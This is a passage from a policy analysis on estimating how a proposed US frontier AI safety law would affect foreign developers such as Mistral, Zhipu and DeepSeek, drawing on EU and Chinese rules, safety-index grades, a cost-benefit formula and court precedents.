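China has also responded to direct American pressure. In 2020, Congress passed a law to remove foreign companies from American stock exchanges if US inspectors could not examine their auditors' work. China had resisted these inspections for years but agreed to them in August 2022, about a month after US regulators added Alibaba to the list of companies at risk of removal. Alibaba had a valuable New York listing to lose. The FRONTIER Act does not threaten anything comparable, and DeepSeek has no American listing.

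China might adopt similar technical practices more readily than a similar law. Like the US government, the Chinese government has reason to fear that an AI model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and a good test for that ability would be useful in both countries. In May 2024, Zhipu joined OpenAI, Google and other companies in promising to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks. The British and South Korean governments organized those commitments, so Zhipu's promise is evidence that a Chinese developer will join an international effort, but not that it will follow an American rule. In February 2025, China supported a statement on AI at a summit in Paris that the United States declined to sign.

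Talks between the US and Chinese governments could let Chinese officials adopt American methods without copying an American law, but the early talks led to little of this. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but announced no shared rules for developers. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was useful, but it did not require DeepSeek or Alibaba to test their models differently.

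After any later talks, an analyst should check whether Chinese regulators went on to require specific practices, such as a shared test for biological weapons risk. A promise to keep talking or to warn each other about emergencies could make both countries safer without spreading the US rule. Even if China adopted an American test after such talks, some of the credit might belong to the diplomacy rather than the rule.

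## Subtracting what would happen anyway and what could get worse

A foreign developer could become safer for reasons other than a US rule, including diplomacy. European law already requires Mistral to test its most powerful models, and Zhipu has made safety promises both at home and abroad. If either company would have improved its testing anyway, the improvement belongs in the baseline and doesn't count as a benefit of the US rule. The analyst also has to subtract any harm the rule causes, for example by driving users to a foreign model with weaker safeguards.

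The baseline is a forecast of what foreign developers would do without the US rule, so describing what they do today isn't enough. If the FRONTIER Act became law on January 3, 2027, large developers would have to publish their first risk frameworks by January 2028. The analyst then has to estimate how Mistral would test its models from 2028 onwards if Congress did nothing. If the US rule led Mistral to hire an auditor in 2028 instead of 2030, the analyst can credit the rule with two years of audits.

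The baseline for a federal rule also includes the state laws. If a company in Seoul publishes a framework in 2027 because SB 53 led its American customers to expect one, California caused the change, and a similar federal requirement a year later would add little.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act is the most important part of the baseline. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence. These risks overlap heavily with the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The EU also covers harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American bill leaves out.

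Any model above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so European duties already apply if its developer offers it in Europe. An open license does not remove them, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Only the EU's safety duties apply to models between the two thresholds. DeepSeek's V3 was below both, although the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

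The act says little about how to comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found it unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks would mean in practice. Independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice, which came out on July 10, 2025. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits companies to writing a risk framework, testing each model before release, protecting its weights and reporting serious incidents. Companies also accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

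In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and none of the five main Chinese developers had signed. The code is voluntary but the EU AI Act is not, so a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the act (European Commission, *General FAQ*). An analyst can read in the code what Mistral has agreed to do, but has much less information about non-signatories such as Alibaba.

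The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and restrict a model's availability in Europe, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

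The Commission sent its first formal questions in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Arab 48 reported that Chinese companies were among them. Accounts differ on what the Commission asked. Arab 48 reported that the requests concerned safety and security. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent safety questions to developers it did not name, while the group of more than 30 received questions about copyright and training data. If Alibaba received only the copyright questions, the requests gave it no new reason to test for biological weapons risk.

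It is too early to know how strictly the Commission will enforce the act. The requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the office's safety unit at just over 40 people, and KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported plans for another 38 staff to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, which might make Mistral a lower priority.

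### Chinese rules and promises

China's binding rules overlap less with a US frontier AI rule. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that has not offered a model to the public there. They restrict what a service may produce and require any service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The DeepSeek weights that Americans download may also lack the filters on the company's chatbot in China.

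China's voluntary guidance is closer to the FRONTIER Act. In September 2025, a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework carries no penalties. If Beijing turned its recommendations on these risks into mandatory standards, the baseline would rise, so less of the benefit could be credited to a US rule.

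Some Chinese companies have also made their own promises. In 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes several of these commitments, which include setting realistic safety baselines, testing infrastructure for security flaws, assessing the risk of misuse in "frontier fields", and prioritizing evaluations in areas such as education, health care and finance. A company could keep these promises while doing very little testing for weapons risk.

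### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, are more specific. Seven of the companies on the UK government's list are based outside the United States: Mistral, Zhipu, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

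According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, each company promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not reduce the risks enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published one.

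An analyst should not assume that Zhipu will have a framework in 2028 just because it promised one in 2024. But the promise still makes it harder to attribute a later framework to US regulation. If Zhipu published one after Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it might be responding to the US rule, to pressure from the other signatories or to the EU.

### Comparing the duties line by line

The table compares the FRONTIER Act's main duties for a large developer with what Mistral and Zhipu must already do or have promised. It assumes that both companies offer a model in Europe trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Zhipu has not signed the EU code, so its column is based on the AI Act and the company's other promises.

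| FRONTIER Act duty | Mistral | Zhipu | What the US rule could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess models for catastrophic risk | AI Act and code | AI Act; Seoul promise | Little for Mistral; more for Zhipu if the EU cannot enforce its rules |
| Publish a risk framework | Must give one to the AI Office; promised in Seoul to publish one | Promised in Seoul to publish one | Publication, and for Zhipu perhaps the framework itself |
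| Publish a report on each new model | Must give the AI Office a detailed report before release | Must document its tests and show the AI Office on request | A public report |
| Protect unreleased weights | AI Act and code | AI Act | Little for Mistral; more for Zhipu if the EU cannot enforce its rules |
| Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" | A faster deadline for some incidents |
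| Yearly independent audit | Yearly assessment by the company itself | No equivalent | The audit |
| Regular summary of risks from internal use | No equivalent | No equivalent | The summary |
| Register with the government | Must notify the Commission of the model | Must notify the Commission of the model | Paperwork with little effect on safety |

Only the last column can count as an effect of the US rule. For Mistral, the most valuable addition is probably the audit. The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would give auditors access to unredacted records and staff, forbid them a financial interest in the developer, and require the developer to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. Under the EU code, Mistral assesses its own framework, but outside experts must test a new model in most cases. The audit would therefore add most by checking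 whether Mistral follows its procedures between releases. If Mistral already followed them, the audit would prevent little harm.

The comparison has to be detailed because the EU code's reporting deadlines vary by type of incident. The code gives a company five days to report the theft of a model's weights, compared with three under the FRONTIER Act, but only two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A US rule would speed up some of Mistral's reports and leave others unchanged.

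Zhipu has more room to improve than Mistral because its existing promises are vaguer and the EU has less power over it. But the United States also has little power over Zhipu, which the Commerce Department has blacklisted, so a large gap in the table does not make a large improvement likely.

A developer can also write a single framework for both the EU and the US. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework that marks which passages derive from the EU code and which from SB 53. An analyst could mark up Mistral's first published framework in the same way. A passage that American law requires would be fairly good evidence of American influence, unless the EU code also requires it.

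### Do companies do what they promise?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows results for the four graded companies that are among the six main foreign developers, and for Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, for comparison. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

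| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Mistral came last even though it had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. This suggests that an analyst who assumed Mistral keeps all its promises would set the baseline too high and give the US rule too little credit.

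However, the grades partly reflect how much companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public documents, and that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The EU code requires Mistral to give its framework to the AI Office but not to publish all of it, so Mistral might have a better framework than its grade suggests.

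The grade for current harms is harder to explain this way, because it draws partly on tests of the models themselves. The reviewers told Mistral to improve its weak results on these tests. But the tests mostly cover everyday harms such as offensive or misleading answers, and a model that does badly on them might still refuse to help with a biological weapon.

Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee good practice. xAI had published one and signed the EU code's safety chapter, but the reviewers gave it an F overall. They found no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. If a US rule led Zhipu to publish a similar document, the analyst should credit the rule with very little.

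Company policies can also get weaker. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. A baseline that assumed each company would keep its current policy would miss such changes. If a US rule stopped a foreign developer from dropping a safeguard, that would be a benefit even though the developer's conduct would not visibly change.

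The reviewers collected their evidence two months before the European Commission could impose its first fine. By January 2028, the Commission will have had that power for 17 months, so projecting Mistral's current grade forward would probably give the US rule too much credit. Two baselines would be better, one in which Mistral fully complies with the AI Act and one in which European enforcement stays weak. For the Chinese companies, the Chinese government's decisions matter more. The reviewers thought Zhipu's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

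### How a US rule could increase risk

A US rule can also have harmful effects abroad. Some of these reach Americans, while others only move revenue from one company or country to another.

| Response to the rule | Example | Effect on Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the US market | DeepSeek closes its chatbot to Americans | Mostly moves revenue if users switch to a well-tested model |
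| Relocation of training | An American developer builds its next data center in the Gulf | Mostly moves revenue, unless the weights are easier to steal there |
| Counter-rule | China forbids Zhipu to show its records to an American auditor | Removes the rule's benefit, and raises risk if Zhipu also stops sharing information that it used to share |
| Leakage of development | A new company trains a dangerous model where no rule applies | Raises risk |
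| Leakage of users | An attacker switches to a foreign model with weaker safeguards | Can raise risk |

A developer could not avoid the FRONTIER Act by moving a data center, because the bill's definitions do not depend on where training takes place. It would also have to give up the American market, which none of the largest American companies could afford to do. A new company might start abroad, but it would also have to find investors, chips and engineers there.

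Counter-rules already exist in other fields. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report an incident that threatens lives to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, so Zhipu might have to break one law to obey the other. If the Chinese law delayed a warning that Zhipu would otherwise have sent voluntarily, Americans would be worse off.

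Companies don't always obey a counter-rule. The EU has forbidden European companies to comply with certain US sanctions since 1996, and it extended the ban in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, since it relied on American banks and investors. DeepSeek has much less to lose in the United States, so it would probably follow Chinese law.

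### Companies that left American stock exchanges

The best-studied case of foreign companies leaving to avoid a strict US rule followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act made executives certify their companies' accounts and required auditors to check internal financial controls. It also applied to foreign companies with shares registered in the United States. Many of them later ended their registration, and critics of the act blamed the cost of compliance.

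In *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (2010), Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found instead that companies left because they no longer needed outside money to finance their growth, which had been the main reason to accept American oversight. Leaving also gave insiders more freedom to benefit themselves at other shareholders' expense.

Their evidence includes Rule 12h-6, a 2007 rule change. Before then, a foreign company with 300 or more American shareholders generally could not end its registration, even if it took its shares off the exchange. The new rule let a company leave if little of the trading in its shares took place in the United States. If compliance costs were the main reason to leave, the companies with the highest costs should have reacted most strongly. Instead, Doidge and colleagues found that share prices reacted worse at companies whose insiders were more likely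 to put their own interests first. Investors in these companies seem to have feared losing the protection of American oversight.

Other researchers blamed the act more. Marosi and Massoud argued in 2008 that it had reduced the net benefit of US registration, particularly for smaller foreign companies. That year, Piotroski and Srinivasan compared new foreign listings in the United States and Britain. They found that large companies' choices did not change after the act, but small companies became less likely to choose Nasdaq over London's market for smaller companies.

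These findings are compatible. The act seems to have deterred small companies that gained little from an American listing, while large companies mostly stayed. But some companies that left after the 2007 change might have wanted to leave for years, so counting every departure after 2002 would exaggerate the act's effect.

The studies suggest that under a frontier AI rule, foreign developers with few American customers would leave the American market first. Developers with the most to hide from an auditor might also be the most eager to leave, which would make the remaining foreign developers look safer on average even if none had improved. An analyst who compared the average safety of foreign developers in that market before and after the rule would then credit the rule with a benefit that did not exist.

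A company that left an American exchange gave up easy access to American investors, but Alibaba could stop offering Qwen in the United States and still have American users, as long as it left the weights online.

### AI products withheld from Europe

AI companies have already delayed products because of European rules. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the US in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of a competition law, and it brought them to European iPhones the following April. These delays over privacy and competition rules lasted months, which suggests that a developer with many customers in a market will usually launch there eventually.

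Meta's Llama 3.2 is a more relevant example for open-weight models. In September 2024, Meta released versions that could interpret images, but its license did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use them. Law-abiding businesses had to find another model, but the restriction did little to reduce misuse because the license could not stop anyone there from getting a copy.

DeepSeek has already left one national market. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned how it handled personal data in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek might respond the same way to a letter from the Commerce Department.

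American restrictions can also take a safer model away from people abroad. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut access to two powerful models in June 2026 to comply with a US national security order. The Commerce Department ordered one of them, Fable 5, suspended within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect. If European customers switched from Anthropic to Mistral, they would move from the institute's highest-graded developer to its lowest. But the European Commission had already proposed favoring European suppliers in sensitive public contracts earlier in June, so part of any such shift would have happened without the US restrictions.

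### When users switch to less safe models

The most serious adverse response is that people who want to do harm switch to foreign models. Suppose 100 would-be attackers use American models, and a US rule lowers each one's chance of causing a catastrophe by 20 percent. If switching to a foreign model tripled an attacker's original chance, the total risk would be higher than before the rule once ten had switched. If foreign models were only as dangerous as American ones were before the rule, the rule would still reduce the total risk unless all 100 switched. The result therefore depends heavily on whether foreign models are more useful to attackers than American models were before the rule.

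There is good reason to doubt the worst case, because an attacker who could do three times better with a Chinese model would have a strong reason to use it already. If attackers choose well, those who switch because of the rule had found the American model more useful, so switching leaves them no better off than before. Leakage could then cancel the rule's benefit but not raise total risk above its earlier level. Leakage could raise total risk if attackers often use whatever model they know best, and only learn how permissive a foreign one is after an American model refuses to help.

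Ordinary customers matter less in the short run, because an Ohio company that moves its customer service from OpenAI to Qwen does not make an attack on a hospital more likely. The switch mostly moves revenue, but over several years paying customers could help a foreign developer train stronger models. An analyst should count this as an added risk only with evidence that the rule caused the customers to leave, since many American companies chose Chinese models for their price before any federal rule existed.

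## Calculating and reporting the estimate

A US rule can lead some foreign developers to test their models better while pushing some attackers towards foreign models with weaker safeguards. An analyst can combine the two effects in one formula:

Net foreign benefit per year = *D* × Σ [ *p* × (*a* × *e* − *o*) ]

The analyst sorts foreign developers into groups, calculates the part in square brackets for each group, adds up the results (the Σ) and multiplies the total by the damage.

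| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *D* | Damage to the United States from one catastrophe |
| *p* | Probability that the group's models cause a catastrophe in a given year without the rule |
| *a* | Added chance that a developer in the group adopts a safer practice because of the rule |
| *e* | Share of the developer's risk that the practice removes |
| *o* | Share by which adverse responses to the rule raise the group's risk |

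*D* covers only harm to Americans, in keeping with Circular A-4's focus on US citizens and residents, so the analyst can add the result to the rule's domestic benefits. The analyst accounts for the baseline in *p* and *a*. For example, if Mistral has a 50 percent chance of hiring an independent auditor with the US rule and a 20 percent chance without it, *a* is 30 percentage points. A group makes Americans safer only if *a* × *e* is larger than *o*.

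An attacker's switch from an American model to a Chinese one counts as an adverse response, even though the Chinese developer has done nothing new. The analyst should subtract this harm from the benefits instead of adding it to the costs. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson 2025) recommends putting an offsetting effect in the same category as the effect it offsets. The net result is the same either way, but consistent labels let readers compare total costs across rules.

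Both the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 warn agencies that they "cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula". Robinson, who has worked on such analyses for over 40 years, considers this one of the circular's most important passages. Analysts can't use the formula to predict how DeepSeek will respond to a US rule. The formula also greatly simplifies by treating all catastrophes as equally damaging and every year as alike. It is still useful because analysts must write down each assumption separately, which lets reviewers challenge them.

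### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage to the United States. At $13 million per death avoided, which is close to the values federal agencies have used recently, that equals about 7,700 deaths. The rule binds only US developers, not allied developers (companies in friendly countries, such as Mistral).

| Group | *p* | *a* | *e* | *o* | Yearly benefit to Americans |
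|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developers | 0.6% | 90% (compliance) | 20% | – | $108 million |
| Allied developers | 0.1% | 30% | 20% | 0% | $6 million |
| Chinese developers | 0.3% | 5% | 10% | 1% | $1.5 million − $3 million |

Without the rule, allied developers would cause an expected $100 million of damage a year, which is 0.1 percent of $100 billion. The rule makes each of them 30 percentage points more likely to adopt a practice that cuts its risk by 20 percent. This lowers the expected damage by 6 percent, or $6 million a year.

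Without the rule, Chinese models would cause an expected $300 million of damage to Americans. Adoption reduces this by only half a percent, or $1.5 million, because few Chinese developers respond and those that do improve less. Attackers who switch to Chinese models add 1 percent, or $3 million. The net effect of the rule is to increase the expected damage from Chinese models by $1.5 million.

The net spillover is $4.5 million a year, about 4 percent of the domestic benefit. That percentage would be the same if *D* were $10 billion or $1 trillion, because both figures are proportional to the damage.

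The analyst should also calculate a high and a low case. In the high case, 60 percent of allied developers and 30 percent of Chinese ones adopt the practice because of the rule. The practice removes 20 percent of the risk at both, and there are no adverse responses. In the low case, nobody abroad adopts the practice, and adverse responses raise the risk from Chinese models by 5 percent. The table compares the benefits with compliance costs of $110 million a year.

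| Case | Foreign spillover | Total benefits | Benefits minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic benefits only | – | $108 million | −$2 million |
| Low | −$15 million | $93 million | −$17 million |
| Central | +$4.5 million | $112.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| High | +$30 million | $138 million | +$28 million |

### Why the pass is fragile

In the central case, the rule's benefits exceed its costs by only about 2 percent, and only because of the spillover. A small change to any one of several guesses would reverse the result.

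| Assumption | Central value | Value at which benefits only equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Added adoption by allied developers | 30% | 17.5% |
| Adverse responses at Chinese developers | 1% | 1.8% |
| Share of risk removed at US developers | 20% | 19.5% |
| Damage from a catastrophe | $100 billion | $98 billion |

Nobody can tell whether better testing removes 20 percent of a developer's risk or 19.5 percent. The domestic estimate is uncertain by far more than $4.5 million, so it makes little sense to treat the spillover as decisive in judging whether the rule is worthwhile. Commerce could close a $2 million gap more convincingly by dropping a duty that costs companies money and does little for safety.

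The outcome could also be worse than the low case. Adverse responses of 5 percent cost Americans $15 million, a leakage of about 14 percent of the rule's domestic benefit. If all the danger the rule removed from American models moved to Chinese ones, *o* would be 36 percent and the loss would be $108 million. Leakage on that scale seems unlikely, but an analyst who chose 5 percent would have to justify that choice.

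An analyst also shouldn't assume the central case is the average outcome. If the low, central and high cases have probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent, the expected spillover is $6 million a year. If the probabilities are 40, 50 and 10 percent, the central case is unchanged, but the expected spillover is minus $0.75 million a year and the rule fails.

The estimate also depends on timing, because adoption abroad may take years while attackers can switch models in an afternoon. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a ten-year delay would make the allied developers' $6 million a year equivalent to about $3 million a year starting now. If the other figures stayed the same, total benefits would fall to about $109.6 million, just below the costs. FATCA, the US law on foreign bank accounts, took about four years to become an international standard, so a delay of several years is plausible even for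 a rule that does spread.

### Break-even analysis

An agency that can't estimate the spillover can still calculate how large it would have to be for the rule to cover its costs. The 2003 circular recommends this method, called threshold analysis, when an important benefit has no reliable dollar value, and OMB kept it in the 2023 revision. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where it could estimate the damage from an attack but not how much a rule would lower the chance of one.

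In the example, if the rule led all allied developers to adopt the safer practice, their adoption would be worth $20 million a year. An analyst can use this figure to work out how much allied adoption would justify the rule at different costs, assuming that no Chinese developer responds.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Spillover needed | Allied adoption needed if no attackers switch | Allied adoption needed if *o* is 1% |
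|---|---|---|---|
| $105 million | None | None | None |
| $110 million | $2 million | 10% | 25% |
| $115 million | $7 million | 35% | 50% |
| $120 million | $12 million | 60% | 75% |
| $130 million | $22 million | Impossible | Impossible |

At a cost of $110 million, a reviewer only has to judge whether the rule would raise the chance that a company like Mistral adopts the practice by at least 25 percentage points. At $130 million, the reviewer doesn't need to make that judgment, because the benefits would not cover the cost even if every allied developer adopted the practice.

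However, a low threshold isn't evidence that adoption will reach it. An agency could also make the threshold look easy to reach by leaving out adverse responses. At a cost of $110 million, the required adoption is 10 percent if no attackers switch but 85 percent if *o* is 5 percent. The analyst should publish the threshold for several values of *o* and compare each with the evidence on how foreign companies have responded to strict rules.

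### Asking experts for the numbers

There are no data for most of the inputs, so an agency might ask experts to estimate them. Robinson lists expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting such estimates, among the methods for combining evidence from several sources.

The agency could recruit experts on different parts of the problem, such as Mistral's customers, Chinese regulation and tests for dangerous abilities. It would ask each expert about events that someone could later check, such as whether Mistral will publish an independent audit by the end of 2029. Each expert would give the probability of the event with the US rule and without it, and *a* would be the difference. For *e* and *o*, they would give a best guess and a range. They could then read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The agency could also ask questions whose answers it already knows and give more weight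 to experts who do well on them.

The EPA used a method of this kind for air pollution. In 2006 it published estimates from 12 experts of how many deaths cleaner air would prevent, and their answers implied more uncertainty than the agency's usual method did. Those experts could draw on decades of health studies, whereas experts on how Chinese developers respond to American rules have only a handful of cases, mostly from other industries. Many would base their answers on the same few articles, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it looked. The people who know a developer best may also work for it or sell to it.

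Averages can hide important disagreement. Suppose four experts think no Chinese developer would respond to the rule and a fifth puts the added chance at 25 percent. Their average is 5 percent, the same as in the example, but none of them gave that estimate. An agency should publish the individual answers and ask what the fifth expert's estimate is based on.

Experts may be most useful for estimating *a*, because they can reason about particular companies. Their estimates of *p* would be much less reliable. If every group's *p* were a tenth of its value in the example, the spillover would still be about 4 percent of the domestic benefit, but total benefits would fall to about $11 million, against costs of $110 million.

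Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs OMB's approval to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Approval can take months, which is a problem under the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline. Robinson wants the government to make survey approval much easier. Until then, Commerce could stay under ten by using a panel of nine experts or interviewing all six main foreign developers.

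### Common errors

An analyst can easily count a company twice if the rule covers it directly. Suppose lawyers conclude that the rule binds Mistral, and that Mistral accounts for $5 million of the $6 million from allied developers. That $5 million is still a benefit, but it should now be counted under compliance, which reduces the net spillover to minus $0.5 million. An analyst who added it to compliance without removing it from the spillover would overstate total benefits by $5 million, twice the margin by which the rule passes.

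Treating a published promise as a reduction in risk is just as serious a mistake. xAI published a framework and still got an F from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, so *e* can be close to zero for a company that has adopted a practice only on paper. If half the allied developers that responded to the rule only published a document, the allied developers' contribution would fall from $6 million to $3 million and the rule would fail. The analyst should estimate *e* from changes in testing, security or release decisions, not from the existence of a framework.

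Several US rules might also deserve credit for the same foreign law. If Commerce analyzed each of the FRONTIER Act's three sets of regulations separately, it could count the full value of a French law three times. The state laws might deserve some of the credit too. One solution is to estimate how likely the French law would be as each American rule is added. If the probability were 10 percent without any US rules, 25 percent with the state laws and 40 percent with the federal regulations as well, the federal regulations together would get credit for 15 percentage points. Commerce would then have to divide that credit among the three sets.

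Robinson wants analysts to separate the effects of an agency's decision from the effects of the statute behind it, because only the agency's decision is still open. If 20 of the 30 percentage points of allied adoption came from the act itself and only 10 from Commerce's minimum requirements, the analyst would credit those requirements with $2 million of the $6 million. The analyst would have to divide the domestic benefits and the costs in the same way.

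Leaving out adverse responses would raise the central estimate from $4.5 million to $7.5 million. It would distort the low case more, raising it from minus $15 million to zero. The spillover would then look as if it might bring little benefit but could not do harm.

Borrowing a multiplier from climate policy would be worse than any of these. An analyst who multiplied the $108 million domestic benefit by 3.9, the ratio from the first Paris pledges, would credit the rule with $421 million a year in foreign benefits without evidence about any AI developer.

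### What a court may demand

If Commerce relied on the spillover to justify its rule, a company could challenge the prediction in court. In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Ginsburg, 2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down a rule whose benefits also depended on how other people would behave. The rule would have let shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of a company's voting power for three years put their own board candidates in the company's election materials. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected this to improve boards and raise share values.

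The SEC thought campaign costs might be limited because some boards would choose not to oppose these candidates. The court found that this prediction had "no basis beyond mere speculation". The SEC had no evidence that boards ever did this, and an American Bar Association committee had told it that boards' legal duties would often require them to oppose the candidates. Commerce would have a similar problem if it predicted that DeepSeek would copy American tests but could not name a Chinese developer that had done anything comparable.

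Ginsburg also criticized the SEC for not estimating what the campaigns would cost. Commenters had supplied figures from recent contests, which ranged from $4 million to $14 million at larger companies. The court thought the SEC should have chosen the most plausible estimate or at least been willing to "hazard a guess". A court may therefore fault an agency for not making an estimate when it has evidence, as well as for guessing without any.

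The evidence on whether the rule would improve boards was mixed. The SEC dismissed studies that found worse results and relied on two that the court considered relatively unpersuasive. An analyst of a frontier AI rule would invite the same criticism by citing Peukert and colleagues' study, which found some voluntary compliance with European privacy law, while omitting Frankenreiter's more sceptical study.

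Other parts of the opinion closely match terms in the formula. The SEC had not estimated how far the new procedure would replace existing election contests. Ginsburg called this a "crucial datum" because without it the SEC could not know how many contests the rule would add. For AI, the equivalent is how many foreign audits would happen without the US rule. The SEC also failed to consider properly whether existing law protected investors in mutual funds. An analyst might make a similar mistake by overlooking what the EU's AI Act already requires of Mistral.

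The court also objected that the SEC assumed shareholders would use the rule often when it estimated benefits but rarely when it estimated costs. Commerce would be similarly inconsistent if it assumed that foreign developers valued American customers enough to pay for an audit, but ignored the possibility that stricter safeguards would send American users to other models.

However, the court did not fault the SEC for cutting its forecast of how many companies would receive nominations each year from 269 to 51. It saw no clear conflict between the figures, because the first assumed looser eligibility rules. Commerce could probably lower its estimate of *a* too if it weakened its requirements between the proposed and final rules, as long as it used the new figure for both benefits and costs.

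A court might be more lenient with Commerce. The SEC has what the court called a "unique obligation" to consider a rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. Guynn (2013), in a student note for the *Virginia Law Review*, thought the court's scrutiny appeared to go well beyond the usual standard for reviewing agencies. The same court was also more forgiving about benefits abroad in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), which concerned a rule that made companies disclose whether their products contained minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court accepted that the SEC had not quantified the benefits, because they would occur far away, in a conflict about which there was little reliable information. It held that an agency does not have to "measure the immeasurable", although it struck down part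 of the rule on free speech grounds.

That decision would help Commerce defend describing the spillover without a number, because Congress had ordered the minerals rule, as it would order the regulations under the FRONTIER Act. But the court also noted that the SEC had no particular expertise in the conflict, and Commerce would struggle to say the same of itself and AI after testing DeepSeek's models. The decision would also be little help if Commerce published a number and relied on it to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

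### Three ways to report it

An agency can add the spillover to the main total, show it on a separate line, or describe it in words. Readers would see quite different results for the invented rule depending on which option the agency chose.

| Method | What readers would see | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the main total | Benefits of $112.5 million, costs of $110 million | Counts every estimated benefit to Americans | A guess about foreign companies decides the result |
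| On a separate line | Benefits of $108 million, costs of $110 million; foreign spillover of $4.5 million (range −$15 million to +$30 million) | Shows how much depends on the guess | Readers may ignore the line or mistake it for a benefit to foreigners |
| In words only | Benefits of $108 million, costs of $110 million, and a paragraph on possible effects abroad | Avoids false precision | Readers can't tell whether the effect is large or small |

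The case for including the spillover in the main total is that a safer hospital in Ohio is worth the same whether OpenAI or Mistral made it safer. Leaving out every uncertain benefit also amounts to guessing that each is worth zero, which is sometimes a bad guess. But including the spillover would make it look as reliable as the domestic estimates, which usually rest on a legal duty that the government can enforce. The spillover depends on a voluntary decision by a company or a political decision by another government.

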